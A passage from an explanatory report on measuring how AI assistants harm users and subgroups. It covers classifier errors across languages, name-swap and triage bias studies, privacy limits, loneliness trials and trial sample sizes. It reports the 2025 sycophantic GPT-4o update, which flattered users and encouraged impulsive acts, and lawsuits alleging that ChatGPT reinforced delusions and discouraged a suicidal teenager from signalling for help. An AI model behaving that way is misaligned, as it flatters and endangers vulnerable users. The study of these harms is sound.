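| In crisis | 1,500 | 1,500 |
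| In crisis and flagged | 1,200 | 750 |
| Not in crisis but flagged | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share of users flagged | 0.17% | 0.23% |

Speakers of language B appear to be in crisis more often, but the real difference is that the classifier misses half of their crises, compared with a fifth for the other group. If ChatGPT showed a helpline number only to flagged users, speakers of language B would get less help despite their higher measured rate.

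Real classifiers make systematic errors, but the published evidence on whether those errors vary by language is indirect. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material and wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their résumés. They treated another model's ratings as correct, but that model could have made the same mistakes as the classifiers. Clio remained accurate across languages, but it was sorting conversations by topic, which is easier than judging whether a teenager's slang is a joke or a sign of distress. OpenAI has said that some content got past its safeguards because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", but did not say whether this happened more often in some languages.

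To measure the gap, fluent reviewers would have to read conversations that the classifier didn't flag. In the example, they would find one missed crisis for every 3,300 unflagged speakers of language A and one for every 1,300 of language B. Sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold would be much faster, provided the auditor weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

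### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Developers can also ask users to rate answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released a harmful update to GPT-4o partly because of such ratings. The update made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. But none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to trust the users' positive response over the testers' doubts.

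The ratings were misleading partly because OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company thinks this helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. High ratings were then weak evidence that the model was good for people, much as accurate cost predictions were weak evidence that the Optum algorithm measured need. OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

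OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon noticed its excessive flattery, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and early usage that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

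OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B test results look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. It planned a trial phase for users who want to give feedback before launch.

These changes should make a repeat less likely, but this problem was unusually easy to notice because the change was sudden and many people saw it at once. If an update instead made the model slightly more agreeable, and only with people who have delusions, few people would complain, and those at risk might rate the model higher than before. An A/B test could detect such a change only if OpenAI looked at that group separately and measured something other than approval.

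### Changing only a name

User ratings can't show whether two people get different answers to the same question, because neither person sees the other's answer. Researchers can make that comparison by repeating a request with one detail changed.

For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI took real first messages to ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name, and generated answers to each message as if it came from users with different names. They couldn't replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else. They tested six models, covered two genders and four racial groups, and analyzed 66 common tasks separately.

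The researchers then used a language model to classify whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Answers vary by chance, so John will sometimes get the nursing advice. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones.

Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs across a random sample of requests in English. Rates were higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers by gender or race.

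The researchers did find some differences that no individual user could have noticed. When the judging model had to choose which of GPT-4o mini's two answers used simpler language, it chose the one for the female name 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters often disagreed with the model about features like this, so the figure is uncertain. But it shows how small a difference the method can measure with 100,000 requests.

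The judging model was also less reliable for some comparisons. Its ratings of harmful stereotypes correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. A low stereotype rate for Hispanic users is therefore much less reassuring than the same rate for women.

### Teams of models in an emergency department

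A similar test can reveal unequal treatment when several models make a decision together. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's stated race. Five copies of the same model assessed each case separately, discussed it for two rounds, and then produced a joint decision that included a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers tested five models and four ways of organizing the discussion, and ran each combination three times.

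In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams gave the Black version of the patients more urgent triage on average, and in the other three there was no gap. The average gap for each of the 20 combinations ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 levels. A gap of 0.05 equals moving one patient in 20 up one level. The direction was very consistent, but all the runs used the same 120 cases from one source, so they aren't 60 independent tests.

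Checking accuracy would not have revealed the gap, because each model's average error differed by no more than 0.034 levels between the Black and White versions of the 60 cases that had a triage level to check against. Reading the models' explanations would not have helped either. In a rerun with two of the models, none of the 1,983 explanations from pairs with different decisions mentioned race.

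Attempts to correct the teams mostly failed. Removing every mention of race before the final step changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the earlier assessments already reflected the difference. Asking each model to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Hiding race from every model at the start removes the gap in this test because the two versions become identical. In a real hospital, though, other details in the record might still reveal a patient's race.

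### Different treatment and different outcomes

Wang and colleagues changed only the patient's race, so they can be confident that race caused the gap, but they can't tell whether the gap would harm anyone. More urgent triage might help Black patients if hospitals tend to underestimate how ill they are, or it might delay care for sicker patients of other races. The recorded triage level doesn't show whether either would happen, because it is a judgment made on arrival and doesn't record how the patient fared.

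Conversely, identical answers can be less safe for one group than for another. Suppose an assistant recommends ibuprofen to everyone who asks about back pain, without asking about kidney disease, which the drug can make worse. A name-swap test would find no difference. But if 5% of group A's users have kidney disease and 15% of group B's do, the same answer puts three times the share of group B's users at risk. Similarly, advice to see a doctor within a week is less safe for a group whose members can't get an appointment.

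Swap tests also keep the wording of a request the same, but users from different groups write differently and ask about different things. Someone with limited English may describe a symptom in fewer words and get a vaguer answer. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect this and cite other research that found bias against such users. A developer could have people from each group describe the same problem in their own words, then ask doctors to judge whether each answer was safe. That would capture differences in writing style, but not what people did with the advice.

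### The privacy objection

People tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and relationships, and many would object to anyone analyzing those conversations, even to find harm. Human review is the most intrusive way to analyze them and is hard to scale. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

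Automated summaries are less intrusive, but they can leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on synthetic chats and recovered medical details about the people in those chats from the summaries. They argue that layers of safeguards are not enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

Anthropic considers such an attack on its real system impractical. It gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the summaries it was about to publish, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit should assume a more capable attacker. The two results don't conflict, because their experiment shows that the method can leak and the Imperial test covered only one release.

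Stronger privacy protection makes small groups harder to study. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum size of clusters substantially in future studies. If the minimum in the earlier example rose from 50 conversations to 500, a problem would have to affect 10% of the small group's conversations to form its own cluster. Anthropic also promises that Clio's general usage research never analyzes a specific person's behavior, which rules out following someone whose condition slowly gets worse. When enforcing its rules, however, the company doesn't apply the minimum sizes, and a few authorized staff can link results to accounts.

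Asking for consent would avoid some of this conflict. Anthropic already interviews volunteers about their use of AI, and its privacy terms allow it to combine their answers with summaries of Claude usage and to compare the answers of people who take part more than once. If the interviews asked about health, work and relevant traits, they could provide some of the information about outcomes and groups that conversations lack. But people in crisis may be among the least likely to volunteer.

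## Measuring what assistants do to people's lives

To find out whether an assistant affects someone's health, schooling, work, money or relationships, researchers have to follow that person after the conversation ends. They have done this mostly for loneliness and mood, which people can report in a questionnaire, and usually for only a few weeks.

### Trials of chatbot use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. After allowing for time spent chatting, voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users. People who had personal conversations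 were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics. These differences were 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

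Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row, which could have removed people who stopped because the chatbot upset them.

The subgroup results are best treated as leads. Women socialized less than men after the four weeks. Older participants and people who had already used companion apps were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers preregistered questions only about voice and topic, according to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). With so many traits to compare afterwards, some differences would probably appear by chance.

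In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) kept far more of their participants. They recruited a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and behaved like a friend.

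Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. But some participants became sadder each week about conversations ending while enjoying them less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, an increase of about four percentage points. The study's four weeks were too short to show how many of these people would come to harm.

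Trials that give people a chatbot can't show what it does to those who have used one for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day between May and July 2026. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no clear effect on mood or time spent working.

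Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had had an account longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. That would fit a harm that builds up slowly, although early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

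The trial was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the effect it found was only a third of that, so its size is uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the two-week group earned $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. Drop-out was also uneven, at 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the one-day group, but this alone probably doesn't explain the result. To cancel the effect, people who dropped out would have to have ended up about 0.85 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, assuming the difference was the same in both groups. A bigger concern for subgroups is that everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users may never have enrolled.

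Results also vary with the product and the comparison. *No Better Than a Notebook* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a two-week trial with nearly 300 new university students. Texting another student reduced loneliness, while chatting with a purpose-built AI companion did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that a well-being app called Flourish produced very small improvements in students' loneliness and sense of belonging.

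### Longer studies and the people who leave them

Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and followed up about a year later. Only 439 (37%) responded, and 108 of these had stopped using chatbots. Sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those who kept using them this way had less contact with other people.

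The researchers applied a statistical correction for selective drop-out, but any correction relies on assumptions about people who never replied. If the app harmed 10% of the original users, and 20% of the harmed users responded compared with 39% of the others, the researchers would find harm in only about 5% of respondents.

Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), an app company's web page, describes another 12-month study, of more than 2,000 adults, in which social-chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. If both effects are real, a simple comparison of heavy and light users will exaggerate how much chatbot use increases loneliness.

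None of these studies measured illness, exam results or debt. A randomized study by Bean and colleagues of medical advice, cited in the Florida Attorney General's (2026) lawsuit against OpenAI, found that people using AI got the diagnosis wrong about as often as people working alone. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and only one was correctly told to seek emergency care. This shows how wording can change an answer, but learning how often people come to harm would require their medical records. Experiments on AI and productivity, several of which Zhao and colleagues cite, have a similar limitation, because higher output today doesn't show whether workers will keep their skills or earn more in five years.

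### How many users a rare harm takes

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people a year go to the hospital in a mental health crisis, and that using an assistant raises this to 1.1 in 1,000. For 80% power at the 5% level, the usual formula for comparing two groups gives:

*n* = [1.96 × √0.0020978 + 0.84 × √0.0020978]² / 0.0001² ≈ 1.64 million

Each arm of the trial must include 1.64 million people for a year. If the harm affects only a subgroup that makes up 2% of users, each arm must include 1.64 million members of that subgroup, and therefore about 82 million users.

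Even this works only if the developer can tell who belongs to the subgroup. Otherwise she can compare only overall rates, where a 10% rise among 2% of users becomes a 0.2% rise. Detecting that would take about 3.9 billion people in each arm, so the trial would need most of the world's population.

More common outcomes are much easier to study. The table uses hypothetical rates and the same 10% relative rise.

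| Outcome in a year | Rate without and with the harm | People per arm, if everyone is affected | Users per arm, if only a known 2% are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing an important exam | 20% and 22% | 6,500 | 325,000 |
| Missing several loan payments | 5% and 5.5% | 31,000 | 1.6 million |
| Hospital visit in a crisis | 0.10% and 0.11% | 1.64 million | 82 million |

A university could run the first study for students in general. Only the largest developers have enough users for the last study. A company with 900 million users would have 18 million in the subgroup, and the assistant would cause about 1,800 extra hospital visits among them each year. The company could detect this by withholding the harmful feature from 5% of its users, because the other 95% would provide a very precise comparison. But hospitals and insurers hold the records of those visits, and the company usually doesn't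 know who is in the subgroup.

### Four ways to get the missing outcomes

A long holdout gives the clearest comparison. For example, a developer could withhold an assistant's memory of past conversations from randomly chosen users for a year or more. The main threat to the comparison is that these users will get the same feature from another assistant. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension to block 36 AI services and could see ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but they had to trust participants not to use a rival on their phones. If half of a holdout group uses a rival with the same harmful feature, the measurable difference halves and the study needs about four times as many people to detect it.

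Withholding a feature is more practical than withholding a model version, because developers replace versions often. The comparison can continue through several updates, but the result will be an average over all of them, so an update that made the feature safer could hide earlier harm.

Releasing a feature region by region would let researchers compare regional exam results or hospital admissions without linking anyone's records. But regions differ in many other ways, and a study with ten regions has only ten units to compare, however many people live in them. As in hospitals, the comparison ends once every region has the feature, possibly before a slow harm appears.

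Panels of volunteers linked to health or school records would be the best way to keep track of people who leave. If the Character.AI users had agreed at the start to share their medical records, researchers could still have followed the health of the 743 who didn't respond a year later. The difficulty is that even a panel of 100,000 users would include only 2,000 people from a 2% subgroup, and those 2,000 would have about two crisis visits a year in total. If the researchers randomly withheld a feature from half of them, they could detect a rise in exam failures from 20% to about 25%. Recruiting more heavily from the subgroup would help, but people who are doing badly may be less willing to join.

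Population statistics include everyone, even people who would never volunteer for a study, but harm to a small group is hard to see in them. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, 40 million of them use an assistant, and 2% of those users are vulnerable. The 10% rise in crisis visits among vulnerable users would add 80 visits to a national total of about 100,000 a year. Chance alone could move that total by about 600 in either direction, and a change in hospital policy could move it much further. National figures can therefore reveal a large, sudden harm, but this one would not show up in them.

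All of these methods get harder as more people use assistants. The few remaining non-users will be unusual, and so a poor comparison group, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues recommend temporary breaks. But a break measures the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started. A student who has relied on an assistant for three years won't recover the lost practice in two weeks. And if a person's friends have all stopped asking one another for help, one person's break won't make them start again.

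### How assistants and users change each other

Developers train assistants partly on what users like, so users' reactions to one version shape the next. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the warm versions of the model 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, on a scale from 0 to 100, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who trains on first impressions will overestimate how much warmth people want over a month.

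The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones behaved more like friends. Training on approval could explain this trend, but developers may also have chosen this behavior for other reasons.

This loop is particularly risky for a small subgroup. Suppose most users mildly prefer a warmer version of an assistant, while 2% become dependent on it and give it top ratings. Training will then strengthen the behavior that harms the 2%, partly because of their own ratings. The Florida Attorney General alleges that default settings also let OpenAI use people's conversations to improve ChatGPT.

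Users also change how they use an assistant. Suppose an assistant misunderstands the health questions of 10% of group A's users and 20% of group B's because of how they write. If all of these users stop asking about their health, the assistant will appear to serve everyone well in the remaining conversations, even though it hasn't improved.

Conversation records can also make a problem seem to grow. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed emotional topics became more comfortable sharing personal information relative to those who discussed politics, and the gap more than doubled in four weeks. An auditor who counts signs of distress in conversations could mistake this growing openness for worsening mental health. Surveys or medical records collected separately from the assistant would help her tell the two apart.

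### What lawsuits and outside researchers have found

Lawsuits have made some long conversations public. In the June 2026 complaint, the Florida Attorney General quotes from a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. According to that suit, ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him.

Like complaints, lawsuits don't show how common a harm is. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives an unofficial count of around 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI in the United States. Groups with less money or family support are probably underrepresented among the plaintiffs. In July, a user with bipolar disorder filed what was reportedly the first lawsuit about OpenAI's effect on disabled people (So, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*, 2026).

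Florida's complaint relies on individual cases, press reports and published research for its evidence of harm. It cites the OpenAI and MIT trial's finding that heavier users were lonelier, but leaves out the researchers' warning that they could not establish cause.

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In November, California's attorney general also accused the company of making deceptive safety claims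 (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

Lists of tragic cases or safeguards can't show whether teenagers who use ChatGPT come to harm more often than similar teenagers who don't. Internal records might come closer. In June, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including user engagement, sycophancy, health data, minors and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). A company spokesperson said OpenAI was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The documents could show whether OpenAI ever compared the effects of its products by age, but they can't include outcome data the company never collected.

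Researchers can get some data with users' permission. In the joint trial, OpenAI removed personal details from participants' conversations before passing them to MIT. Zhao's team did not need a developer's help, because 326 participants shared their own ChatGPT usage records. The records were a valuable check on participants' own reports. After the trial, people in the two-week group reported using AI much less than people in the one-day group, but the records showed no clear difference.

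### Is this much monitoring justified?

Linking people's use of an assistant to their medical records would create a database that criminals, insurers and the police might want. A holdout of 45 million people would also be an experiment on users who may not know they are part of it. The average effects measured so far are small and many people benefit from assistants, so it is reasonable to ask why a chatbot should need more surveillance than a phone or a search engine.

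Florida's lawsuit shows how hard it is to satisfy both concerns. The Florida Attorney General objects to OpenAI collecting private information about people's health, finances and children. In the same complaint, the Attorney General criticizes the company for not verifying ages and not letting parents see what their children tell ChatGPT, but doing either would require OpenAI to collect or share more information.

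Much of the monitoring can be done without reading anyone's conversations. To compare hospital visits between people with and without a feature, an auditor needs to know only who had the feature and when, who belongs to the subgroup, and who went to the hospital. An independent body could match those records and release only the totals. Developers already try out new versions on randomly chosen users, so extending one of those tests would intrude on people less than reading their conversations. Linking the results to health or school records is a bigger step, and users should have to agree to it.

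Small average effects are also weak evidence that no subgroup is being harmed. For an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, a sensible start would be a consenting panel that tracks fairly common outcomes and includes extra people from groups with a known reason for concern, such as teenagers and people with serious mental illness. The cost would be out of proportion for an assistant with a few thousand users. Even a very large panel would fall well short of 82 million people per arm, so requiring consent means accepting that some rare harms to small groups will go undetected.
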